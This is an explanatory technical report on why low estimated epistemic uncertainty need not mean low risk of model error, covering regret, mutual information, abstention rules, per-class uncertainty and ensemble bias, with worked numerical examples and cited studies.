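# Why low epistemic uncertainty does not guarantee low risk of model failure, and what a second signal adds

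## What epistemic uncertainty and risk measure

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a prediction's uncertainty that comes from not knowing the true relation between input and outcome. More data or a better model could reduce it. The rest, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even for the best possible predictor. Engineers estimate both to decide when a machine learning model should answer and when a person should take over. A method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty, called the epistemic estimate, is usually the disagreement among several models that all fit the training data.

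Models can agree and all be wrong. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven commercial AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real patient cases. All seven missed the same hidden second fracture on one hip film. None of the failing answers in the full set contained an expression of doubt, a request for better imaging or a refusal to answer. The set is small, and the physicians chose cases that they expected to defeat the systems, so the overall pass rate of 21% does not indicate everyday error rates. (The authors may also offer evaluations on the unpublished cases as a service.) They observed agreement between products and confident wording, and did not compute an epistemic estimate, but a measure of the seven systems' disagreement about that second fracture would have been zero.

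Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained a set of neural networks on artificial data for which they knew the true curve. Where the curve oscillated quickly and the data contained almost no noise, the networks' average prediction missed the curve, but the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low because it does not include systematic bias.

A prediction can be wrong even when its estimated epistemic uncertainty is low. Explaining why this happens, and when a second signal (a score computed in addition to the uncertainty estimate) catches errors that the first misses, requires defining what the estimate measures.

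### Risk and regret at one input

Take a single input $x$, say one X-ray. The outcome $y$ can still vary, because two patients with indistinguishable films may have different conditions. Write $p^*(y \mid x)$ for the true probabilities. A loss function puts a cost on each combination of prediction and outcome, and the risk at $x$ is the expected loss of the model's prediction there. The best possible predictor, one with full knowledge of $p^*$, also has a risk at $x$, and usually not zero. That is the aleatoric part. Regret is the amount by which the model's risk exceeds it. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, write the three quantities as

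$$T^*(x) = A^*(x) + E^*(x),$$

that is, risk = aleatoric part + regret. The identity holds by construction, for any loss. Much of the literature says "excess risk" instead of regret, and *DEUP* (2021) argues that estimating it is a sound way to measure epistemic uncertainty.

The size of each part depends on the loss. Paplhám and colleagues give an example with two classes in which the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.55. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Brier loss is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome coded as zeros and ones. The 0/1 loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a correct one. In the table below, the regrets come from their paper and the other columns follow from their formulas.

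| Loss | Aleatoric part | Regret | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (natural logarithm) | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Brier loss | 0.18 | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| 0/1 loss | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the model and the best possible predictor both pick "cat", and both are wrong one time in ten. The regret is zero, but the prediction can still fail, so regret and risk are different quantities.

Regret can't be computed from an ordinary dataset because it depends on the true probabilities $p^*$, and most datasets have only one label per input. Paplhám and colleagues therefore use datasets in which many people labelled the same item. One of them, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and the distribution of those labels serves as an estimate of $p^*$. This method works on benchmarks but not for a model in use, because its inputs don't come with such labels.

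### Why the estimate is an expected regret

What a learner does have is its training data $D$ and a family of candidate models, each with its own parameter setting $\theta$. The data rule out some settings and leave others plausible, and Bayesian learning expresses this as a posterior distribution $p(\theta \mid D)$, which gives every setting a weight. For each $\theta$ one can compute the regret $E_\theta(x)$ that the prediction would have if $\theta$ were the truth. Averaging over the posterior gives

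$$\bar{E}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)}\left[E_\theta(x)\right].$$

The same averaging applies to the risk and the aleatoric part, and the averages still add up. According to Paplhám and colleagues, a Bayesian learner can compute only these averages. The epistemic estimate is therefore an expected regret. The realised regret, which the user incurs, depends on the single true $\theta$ and can be far from the expected regret at a given input. If the model family does not contain the truth, the two no longer match exactly, even on average.

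Computing the average requires a set of plausible models, which most often come from a deep ensemble. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes training several networks with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions. The alternative is to sample from the posterior over a network's weights. Exact sampling is intractable for deep networks, so *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) lists deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout as approximations. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network several times on the same input, randomly switching off parts of it each time, and treats the differing outputs as samples.

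Neither source guarantees variety. Jiménez and colleagues point out that the members of a deep ensemble are all trained on the same data, so their spread measures the effect of randomness in training, not how the prediction would change with a different sample of data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace slow engineering simulations, adds that members with highly correlated solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

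### The variance formula

For regression, where the outcome is a number, the usual estimate comes from splitting the variance of the prediction:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric estimate}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\left(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]\right)}_{\text{epistemic estimate}}.$$

Each model predicts a mean and a noise variance. The aleatoric estimate is the average of the noise variances, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of the means. Franc and Paplham show that under squared loss, the epistemic estimate equals the expected regret.

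Suppose two equally plausible models predict the length of a hospital stay. One gives a mean of 10 days and the other 14, each with a noise variance of 9, so the combined prediction is 12 days. The regret is $(12-10)^2 = 4$ if the first model is true and $(12-14)^2 = 4$ if the second is. The expected regret is therefore 4, which equals the variance of the two means. Adding the noise variance gives a total variance of 13. If the true mean is instead 20 days, the realised regret is $(12-20)^2 = 64$, but the ensemble's expected regret is still 4 because it is calculated only from the two models' predictions.

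Something similar shows up in the worked example of Franc and Paplham, where everything has a closed form. They fit a straight line by Bayesian methods and assume that the noise variance at each input is known. The epistemic estimate at an input is then

$$\mathbf{x}^{\top}\left(\mathbf{X}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{X} + \boldsymbol{\Lambda}^{-1}\right)^{-1}\mathbf{x},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ contains the input and a constant, $\mathbf{X}$ does the same for all the training inputs, $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ holds the noise variances and $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$ the prior variances of slope and intercept. The training outcomes do not appear anywhere in it. The estimate falls as training inputs accumulate near $\mathbf{x}$, whatever the outcomes turned out to be. A line through points that really follow a curve gets the same epistemic estimate as a line through points that follow a line,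 provided that the inputs and the noise are the same. This is a feature of a very simple model with known noise, and neural networks do respond to the outcomes, but it makes plain that the formula contains no check of the fit.

### Mutual information, with two models and two classes

For classification the standard estimate uses entropy. The entropy of a set of class probabilities is $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, in bits. It is 0 when one class has probability 1, and for two classes it peaks at 1 bit when both have probability 0.5. With $M$ models that output the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, the epistemic estimate is

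$$I = H\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty. The second is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The difference is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, which is how much we expect seeing the outcome to tell us about which model is right. Under log loss, this difference is also the expected regret.

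Three cases with two models cover most of what matters. The first two columns give each model's probability for class 1.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same averaged prediction, 0.5, and the same total entropy. They differ only in the individual outputs. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same distinction for larger ensembles, calling the uncertainty aleatoric if every member spreads its probability evenly over the classes and epistemic if each member is certain of a different class.

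In the third row both measures are low, so a user would normally trust the prediction. If the true probability is 0.99, the prediction fails one time in a hundred, whereas if it is 0.1, the prediction fails nine times in ten and the realised regret under log loss is about 5.5 bits, although the mutual information is still 0. The table cannot distinguish these cases because the true probability is not one of its inputs. Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026) encounter this problem in *IMPACT-Seg* with software that outlines organs on medical scans. They compare its outlines on two scans of the same patient, and caution that a method that makes the same error on both scores high on agreement.

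The choice of loss affects the estimate of epistemic uncertainty as well as the regret. Under 0/1 loss, Franc and Paplham's formula averages the models' highest class probabilities and subtracts the highest probability in the averaged prediction. If two models give class 1 the probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the mutual information is about 0.09 bits, but the 0/1 estimate is $0.75 - 0.75 = 0$ because both models choose the same class. A report of zero epistemic uncertainty is therefore incomplete unless it includes the formula used.

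### Scoring a list of predictions

An uncertainty score is useful if it changes what happens to a prediction. In selective prediction, the model answers where the score is low and abstains where it is high. Coverage is the share of inputs on which it answers, and the selective risk is the average loss on those. A stricter threshold lowers the coverage, and with a good score the risk falls too. (The ideal score for this purpose is the risk itself, of which regret is only one part.)

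The table lists six invented predictions ordered by score, with the most certain at the top. The last two columns give the coverage and error rate when the model answers every case down to that row.

| Score | Outcome | Coverage | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | correct | 1/6 | 0 |
| 0.05 | wrong | 2/6 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | correct | 3/6 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | correct | 4/6 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | correct | 5/6 | 0.20 |
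| 0.80 | wrong | 6/6 | 0.33 |

The second line is a confident failure, a wrong prediction with a low score. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average risk over all coverages, and lower is better. Here it is the mean of the last column, 0.27. The best possible order, with both errors at the bottom, would give 0.09, and a random order would give 0.33 on average, which is the error rate.

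AUROC measures something narrower, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Two errors and four correct predictions make eight pairs. The error at 0.80 scores higher than all four correct predictions, and the error at 0.05 scores higher than only one, so the AUROC is 5/8, or 0.625. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers also report AUROC for out-of-distribution detection, the task of telling inputs from a new source apart from inputs that resemble the training data. A high AUROC on that task means the score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but it does not establish that the score ranks errors above correct answers.

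AUROC and AURC treat confident failures differently. Swapping the first two outcomes in the table makes the most certain prediction wrong. AUROC then drops from 0.625 to 0.5, which is chance. AURC rises from 0.27 to 0.44, well above the 0.33 of a random order, because an error on the most certain prediction counts at every level of coverage. AURC is more informative for someone who plans to answer only the safest few cases.

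AURC mixes the quality of the score with the accuracy of the model, so a model that rarely errs gets a low AURC even with a useless score. Paplhám and colleagues therefore rescale it so that the best order gets 0 and a random one gets 1. This puts the original table at about 0.74, if the best order is the one with both errors last. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) gives both measures for X-ray classifiers and shows how much this matters in practice. On one collection of images, a network was wrong in 656 of its 1,160 decisions to flag a finding and in 985 of its 34,828 decisions not to flag one. A random order would have an AURC of about 0.57 for the flagged findings and 0.03 for the unflagged ones. A score computed from the network's own output had an AUROC of 0.685 for the flagged findings and 0.842 for the unflagged ones, and the difference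 in error rates does not by itself affect these two values.

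## Random outcomes and costly errors

Suppose 40% of patients with certain test results relapse within a year, and a model has learned this figure exactly from a very large number of cases. Its best single guess for the next such patient is "no relapse", which is wrong 40% of the time. The regret is zero, because the best possible predictor would make the same guess from the same test results. Training on more of these cases would not reduce the errors, but a new blood test might, by adding information to the model's input.

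Suppose another patient has a true relapse chance of 5%, but the model predicts 10%. Under log loss, the regret is about 0.02 for this patient and 0 for the 40% patient, while the risk is 0.22 for this patient and 0.67 for the 40% patient. The guess "no relapse" is wrong eight times as often for the 40% patient, yet even a perfect measurement of regret would rank the 5% patient as more uncertain. A better epistemic estimate therefore can't correct this ranking.

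### Two rules for abstaining

The classical rule for abstaining puts a price on it. Franc and Paplham trace it to a 1970 paper by C. Chow. Each abstention costs a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, in the same units as the loss. At any input the model can either answer, at an expected loss equal to the risk, or abstain, at a cost of $\varepsilon$. The cheapest policy is to abstain wherever

$$T^*(x) > \varepsilon.$$

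If handing a case to a doctor is as bad as 0.3 errors, the model abstains on the 40% patient and answers for the 5% patient. Chow's original rule assumes the true probabilities are known, so all of the risk is aleatoric. For a learned model, Franc and Paplham replace this risk with its posterior average. Under 0/1 loss, that average is one minus the highest class probability in the averaged prediction, so an ensemble can apply the rule without a separate measure of disagreement.

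The proposed epistemic reject option penalizes the model only for regret when it answers, and by a fixed amount $\delta$ when it abstains. For any fixed set of inputs on which the model answers, the loss of the best possible predictor is a constant, so the ordinary Bayesian prediction is still the best answer. The model should therefore abstain wherever the expected regret $\bar{E}(x)$ exceeds the penalty $\delta$. For the 40% patient, the regret is zero, so the model answers however small $\delta$ is.

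The right choice between these rules depends on who takes over when the model abstains. A doctor who has the same test results as the model and knows the true probabilities will also be wrong about 40% of such patients. Abstaining then incurs a loss of $\delta$ for the doctor's time plus the aleatoric part $A^*(x)$. It is worthwhile only if $T^*(x) > A^*(x) + \delta$, which is equivalent to the epistemic reject option's condition, $E^*(x) > \delta$. Chow's rule fits when the person taking over can find the answer another way, such as by a biopsy, with about the same loss for every patient.

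Franc and Paplham compared the rules on simulated random cubic curves with noise that grew from left to right, and averaged the results over 3,000 trials. They scored each rule by its average regret over all coverages. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty gave the lowest regret at every training set size. With few training points, ranking by total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the total was epistemic. With many points, ranking by total uncertainty gave results close to those of ranking by noise alone. The model family contained the true curve and the model was given the noise variance, which is close to the best case for an epistemic estimate.

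### One score for a limit on risk and a limit on regret

A hospital might want to cap the error rate on the cases its model handles, and separately cap the errors that a better model would have avoided. Paplhám and colleagues treat this as one problem: make the coverage as large as possible while the average risk of the accepted predictions stays below $r$ and their average regret stays below $\gamma$. They prove that the best policy is always to answer where

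$$(1-\lambda)\,A^*(x) + \lambda\,E^*(x) \le \tau, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le \lambda \le 1,$$

for some weight $\lambda$ and threshold $\tau$ that depend on the two limits.

To outline the proof, let $C(x)$ be 1 where the model answers and 0 where it abstains. Both limits apply to averages over the answered inputs, which are ratios and therefore awkward to optimise. Multiplying each limit by the coverage of the best policy turns it into a limit on a plain expectation. The best policy stays the same, because any policy that met the new limits at a higher coverage would have averages below the original limits, and so would have beaten it in the original problem.

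The next step gives each limit a price (a Lagrange multiplier), $\nu_r$ per unit of risk and $\nu_\gamma$ per unit of regret, against a gain of 1 per unit of coverage. The best policy minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[C(x)\left(\nu_r T^*(x) + \nu_\gamma E^*(x) - 1\right)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[C(x)\left(\nu_r A^*(x) + (\nu_r + \nu_\gamma) E^*(x) - 1\right)\right].$$

Nothing in this expression links one input to another, so the model should answer wherever the inner bracket is negative. Dividing the two weights by their sum gives the form in the theorem, with

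$$\lambda = \frac{\nu_r + \nu_\gamma}{2\nu_r + \nu_\gamma}.$$

A limit that does not bind has a Lagrange multiplier of zero. If only the limit on risk binds, $\lambda = 1/2$ and the score is half the total risk, which is Chow's rule. If only the limit on regret binds, $\lambda = 1$ and the score is the regret, which is the epistemic reject option. The weight on regret is never smaller than the weight on noise because regret counts towards both limits and noise counts towards only one. The proof assumes that the scores have no ties. Under 0/1 loss, however, the regret is exactly zero at many inputs, and the best policy may have to answer a random share of the tied inputs.

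For example, a model might make predictions at two inputs under squared loss. At input A, the noise variance is 0.40 and the prediction equals the true mean, so the regret is 0. At input B, the noise variance is 0.05 and the prediction misses the true mean by about 0.39, so the regret is 0.15.

| $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B | Input accepted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (total risk, halved) | 0.20 | 0.10 | B |
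| 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.12 | tie |
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.14 | A |
| 1.00 (regret alone) | 0 | 0.15 | A |

A policy based on total risk abstains on A first, while one based on regret alone abstains on B first. A and B tie at $\lambda = 0.70$, where a unit of regret has 4/3 the weight of a unit of risk.

Paplhám and colleagues also built a one-dimensional regression problem in which every quantity is known exactly. One region has a fast-oscillating curve and little noise, another has few training points, and a third has a lot of noise. They marked the 20% of inputs with the highest true risk and the 20% with the highest true regret. Only about two fifths of the inputs in each set were also in the other (an overlap of 0.26 as a share of the two sets combined). Risk was highest in the noisy region, while regret was highest where the fitted curve was wrong.

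### What fourteen methods achieved on images with repeated labels

The theorem concerns the true $A^*$ and $E^*$, but a user has only estimates. To test how much this matters, Paplhám and colleagues ran fourteen methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, on datasets with repeated human labels. These were CIFAR-10H, eight image collections from the DCIC suite (with subjects such as plankton and tree species) and a set of faces with many guesses of each person's age. On all of these except CIFAR-10H, they trained the networks in two ways, with a single label per image and with the full distribution of human labels.

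The distinction between risk and regret hardly mattered on most of these datasets. The table gives the share of the true risk that is regret, and the rank correlation between true risk and regret across test images (1 means the same order, 0 means unrelated orders). All values are medians over the methods, under log loss.

| Dataset | Training labels | Regret as a share of risk | Correlation of risk and regret |
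|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | one per image | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Pig | one per image | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Pig | full distribution | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Treeversity#6 | one per image | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Treeversity#6 | full distribution | 0.23 | 0.52 |

On CIFAR-10H, the networks erred mostly on pictures that people also found ambiguous, so noise and regret were high on the same images. Ranking the images by noise and by regret gave different orders when the networks learned from the full distribution of labels. Such a network can correctly predict an even split between "cat" and "dog" for a blurry picture, so its risk there is high but its regret is zero. The gap between risk and regret therefore depends on the training as well as the images.

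Pig and Treeversity#6 are real tests of the theorem because a weighted sum can beat a single score on them. For each method, Paplhám and colleagues examined the combinations of coverage, risk and regret it could reach by thresholding any weighted sum of its aleatoric and epistemic estimates. They measured how far these fell short of the combinations possible with the true values, and called this shortfall the Pareto gap, where 0 is optimal and 1 corresponds to a random order. The median gap across methods was 0.40 on Pig and 0.28 on Treeversity#6. The best weighted sum had a gap only 4% smaller than the method's best single estimate on Pig, and 9% smaller on Treeversity#6. For a method with these median values, that is an improvement from about 0.42 to 0.40 on Pig and from about 0.31 to 0.28 on Treeversity#6.

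Even these gains are probably optimistic, because Paplhám and colleagues chose the weights on the test images, using the true risks and regrets, whereas a user has to choose them in advance. A few methods gained more. For example, BatchEnsemble, an efficient kind of ensemble, cut its gap by 22% on Treeversity#6. But the study used one network architecture per dataset and three random seeds on these collections, so the result for any single method is weak evidence.

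The problem seems to be the estimates, which omit systematic error and don't measure what their names suggest. On CIFAR-10H, the aleatoric estimate ranked images by their true regret better than the epistemic estimate did for thirteen of the fourteen methods, though often only slightly. For deep ensembles, the aleatoric estimate scored 0.450 and the epistemic estimate 0.478, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. The method with the smallest Pareto gap on that dataset, at 0.06, was an evidential network, which predicts a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass. Its two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.999, so it effectively had only one score.

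In practice, the theorem is more useful for choosing what to estimate than for supplying a formula. The choice of $\lambda$ makes no difference where risk and regret rank inputs the same way, and current estimates are too poor for it to help much where they don't. Someone who wants fewer errors should start with an estimate of the total risk. The theorem supports ranking by epistemic uncertainty alone only if regret is the sole quantity under a limit. A weighted sum may become worthwhile if the second score comes from a better source than the same set of models.

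Regret is an unreliable guide to which images to label. Paplhám and colleagues selected the images with the highest true regret for labelling. On the typical DCIC collection, this did 0.2% or 4% worse than selecting images at random, depending on the training labels, while on the age dataset it did 2.8% to 7.5% better. High regret on an image means that the model is wrong there, but labelling that image may not improve predictions elsewhere.

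### When one error costs more than another

So far, this report has treated errors of the same size as equally harmful. In medicine, missing a dangerous condition usually does far more harm than a false alarm, so a small probability of such a condition can carry a large risk even when the model estimates that probability precisely.

Say that a missed case of a grave disease costs 100, a false alarm costs 1 and a referral to a specialist costs 0.5 (the figures are invented). A patient has the disease with probability $p$, and the model knows $p$ exactly. The answer "healthy" has an expected cost of $100p$ and the answer "ill" has an expected cost of $1-p$. Chow's rule compares the cheaper of the two with 0.5:

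| Probability of disease | Cost of "healthy" | Cost of "ill" | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.999 | answer "healthy" |
| 3% | 3 | 0.97 | refer |
| 60% | 60 | 0.4 | answer "ill" |

The model should refer every patient with a probability between 0.5% and 50%. If both errors had a cost of 1 and the referral cost stayed the same, it would never refer anyone. Mutual information is zero in all three rows because the plausible models agree on $p$. No threshold on mutual information could therefore single out the 3% patient. Putting the costs into the loss before computing the risk solves this problem.

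### Splitting mutual information by class

The plausible models may also disagree about $p$, and then it matters which classes the disagreement concerns. Mutual information is a single number and does not separate doubt about two harmless conditions from doubt about a harmless and a dangerous one. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split it into one contribution per class:

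$$C_k(x) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{2\mu_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that a sampled model gives to class $k$, $\mu_k$ is the mean of these probabilities and $\mathrm{Var}[p_k]$ is their variance.

The formula comes from approximating the entropy of each model's prediction by a quadratic around the mean prediction. The linear term averages to zero over the models. The second derivative of the entropy with respect to $p_k$ is $-1/p_k$, and the mixed derivatives between classes are all zero, so the quadratic term is a sum with one piece per class. Subtracting the average entropy from the entropy of the average then leaves

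$$I \approx \sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{2\mu_k},$$

in units of natural logarithms.

The division by $\mu_k$ matters most for rare classes. A probability with mean $\mu_k$ can't have a variance above $\mu_k(1-\mu_k)$, so a class with a mean probability of 0.01 has a variance below 0.01 even if the models disagree about it as much as possible. The upper bound on $C_k$ is $(1-\mu_k)/2$, which is close to one half for a rare class.

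Suppose two models classify scans as healthy, mild disease or severe disease. On scan P, the models give these classes the probabilities (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.40, 0.50, 0.10). On scan Q, they give (0.56, 0.40, 0.04) and (0.44, 0.40, 0.16). The averaged prediction is (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) for both scans.

| Scan | $C$ healthy | $C$ mild | $C$ severe | Sum | Exact mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
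| P | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0227 |
| Q | 0.0036 | 0 | 0.0180 | 0.0216 | 0.0229 |

Mutual information is almost the same for both scans, but on scan Q most of it concerns severe disease. A clinic that can review only one of them should probably choose Q. But splitting mutual information by class doesn't help with the 3% patient. If every model gives severe disease a probability of 3%, the variance and the class's contribution are both zero, however harmful a missed case would be. Per-class contributions measure epistemic uncertainty about each class, so a user still has to compute the expected cost separately.

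Toure and Stephens tested the split on photographs of the retina from people at risk of diabetic eye disease. They pooled 39,970 images, held out 7,948 for testing, and sorted the disease into four grades. They called the upper two grades critical because these patients need treatment. They measured the share of critical cases that the model labelled as safe, among those on which it did not abstain, and averaged it over all coverages. A lower share is better. They computed the scores from three sources of plausible models: a Bayesian network with 30 sampled predictions per image, Monte Carlo dropout with 30, and a deep ensemble of five.

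| Score used for abstaining | Bayesian network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.604 | 0.249 | not reported |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.425 | 0.354 |
| Variance summed over critical grades | 0.650 | 0.463 | 0.447 |
| Largest $C_k$ among critical grades | 0.285 | 0.419 | 0.390 |
| Cross-boundary score | 0.416 | 0.197 | 0.223 |

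With the Bayesian network, the measure was about 35% lower using the largest critical $C_k$ than using mutual information. The two were about equal with Monte Carlo dropout, and mutual information did better with the deep ensemble. The largest critical $C_k$ did better than raw variance with all three methods, which supports dividing by $\mu_k$.

The last row uses a score that Toure and Stephens designed as a fallback. For each pair of a safe grade $i$ and a critical grade $j$, it multiplies $\sqrt{C_i C_j}$ by the strength of the negative correlation between the two grades' probabilities across the sampled predictions, then sums the products. The score is high when probability shifts between a safe and a critical grade from one sample to the next. It was the best score for Monte Carlo dropout and the deep ensemble, but clearly worse than the largest critical $C_k$ for the Bayesian network.

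Toure and Stephens attribute the reversal under Monte Carlo dropout to the quadratic approximation, which is poor when the sampled probabilities are very skewed. To check for this, they compute the ratio of the next term in the expansion to $C_k$ and treat values above 0.3 as a warning. For the most severe grade, 63% of images passed this check with the Bayesian network but only 22% with Monte Carlo dropout. A poor approximation can't explain the result for the deep ensemble, where at least 85% of images passed for every grade and mutual information still outperformed the largest critical $C_k$.

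A simpler score nearly matched the new one in the setting where the new one did best. Toure and Stephens merged the four grades into two groups, safe and critical, and computed ordinary mutual information between them and the model. With the Bayesian network, this scored 0.284, against 0.285 for the largest critical $C_k$. They left it out of their main comparison because it is not part of their framework and its computation failed on some images with a safe probability very close to 0 or 1. The similar results suggest that much of the gain came from ignoring disagreement within each group, which doesn't require the per-class formula. A team that considers some errors worse than others would need labelled critical cases from its own setting to choose among these scores, since their ranking changed with the method used to sample models.

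Plain mutual information did poorly with the Bayesian network because it barely distinguished missed severe cases from recognised ones. Among images of the most severe grade, it averaged 0.024 on the 107 that the network called healthy and 0.026 on the 128 that the network classified correctly. By the paper's error counts, the network labelled about 37% of critical cases as safe when it answered every case. Abstaining on the 20% of images with the worst scores lowered that share only to 34% with mutual information and to 30% with the largest critical $C_k$.

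## Errors that every plausible model shares

A model can also be wrong on an input where the outcome has almost no noise and a better model would be right. The regret is then high, but the estimated epistemic uncertainty stays low if all the plausible models make the same mistake.

### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose the outcome at $x$ is $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f(x)$ is the true mean and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Training on a dataset $D$ with a random seed $\gamma$ produces the prediction $\hat{f}_{D,\gamma}(x)$. Another dataset or seed would have produced a different one. Write $\bar{f}(x)$ for the average prediction over all datasets of the same size and all seeds. Leaving out the $x$, the error on a new outcome is

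$$y - \hat{f}_{D,\gamma} = \varepsilon + (f - \bar{f}) + (\bar{f} - \hat{f}_{D,\gamma}).$$

Squaring and averaging gives three squares and three cross terms. The cross terms all average to zero, because the noise in a new outcome is independent of the training run, $f - \bar{f}$ is a constant, and $\bar{f} - \hat{f}_{D,\gamma}$ averages to zero by the definition of $\bar{f}$. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - \hat{f}_{D,\gamma})^2\right] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(f - \bar{f})^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{D,\gamma}(\hat{f}_{D,\gamma})}_{\text{variance}}.$$

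The noise is the aleatoric part of the risk. Squared bias and variance together make up the regret, averaged over training runs. The variance splits again, into a part due to the seed and a part due to the dataset:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{D,\gamma}(\hat{f}_{D,\gamma}) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat{f}_{D,\gamma})\right] + \mathrm{Var}_D\left(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat{f}_{D,\gamma}]\right).$$

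The members of a deep ensemble share one dataset, so their spread estimates only the seed variance. Averaging the predictions of $M$ members divides this variance by $M$ but leaves the bias and the dataset variance unchanged. The epistemic estimate of a large ensemble therefore measures the one error component that averaging has already mostly removed from the ensemble's prediction.

Say that five members predict 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.0 and 10.1, and the true mean is 12. The variance of the five predictions is 0.004, and the squared error of their average is 4, a thousand times as much. A hundred more members trained in the same way would probably also predict about 10. (Some of the gap could come from an unlucky dataset instead of bias. One dataset can't show how much.)

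### Two hundred networks on a known curve

Jiménez and colleagues distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty, and four of them fit into this decomposition.

| Source | Origin | Place in the decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | The model family does not contain the truth | Bias |
| Estimation bias | Limited data and regularisation pull the average prediction away from the best model in the family | Bias |
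| Data uncertainty | Another training sample would give another model | Variance |
| Procedural uncertainty | Another seed would give another model | Variance |
| Distributional uncertainty | The data in use differ from the training data | None |

Large neural networks can in principle represent almost any function, so Jiménez and colleagues emphasise estimation bias. Regularisation methods, such as stopping training early, keep a network from fitting noise. They reduce variance and increase bias, so they can lower the estimate of epistemic uncertainty while raising the part of the error that the estimate omits.

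Their synthetic problem is the curve

$$y = \sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x + 0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = x^4.$$

Between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.4$, the curve oscillates more than seven times with almost no noise. From there to $x = 1$, it descends smoothly while the noise variance grows to 1. The inputs follow a beta distribution that puts only about 18% of them below 0.4, so a training set of 100 points has about 18 in the oscillating region, too few for a general-purpose network to recover the curve. Yet an ensemble of ten networks produced a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty in that region.

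Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from the same source and trained networks from 10 initialisations on each to find out which part of the variance the ensemble had captured. The variance across these 200 networks, which they call the reference distribution, includes the effects of both dataset and seed. The table gives averages over the test inputs. A bootstrap ensemble trains each member on a random resample of the data. The last two rows are Bayesian methods that approximate the posterior over the network's weights.

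| Method | Variance, 100 points | Bias, 100 points | Variance, 500 points | Bias, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (200 networks) | 0.041 | 0.084 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.125 | 0.003 | 0.085 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.190 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.179 | 0.378 | 0.129 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.133 | 0.487 | 0.115 |

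With 100 training points, the deep ensemble's epistemic estimate was about a sixth of the reference variance. Without the dataset component, the reference was much closer to the ensemble's estimate, as the decomposition predicts. The bias column appears to be in the outcome's units, not squared units, so comparing it directly with the variance would exaggerate the difference. But squaring the deep ensemble's bias of 0.147 still gives 0.022, three times its epistemic estimate.

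Even a perfect measurement of variance would not detect errors that every plausible model shares. In the oscillating region, the variance of the reference distribution shrank as the training sets grew, but the average prediction remained far from the curve.

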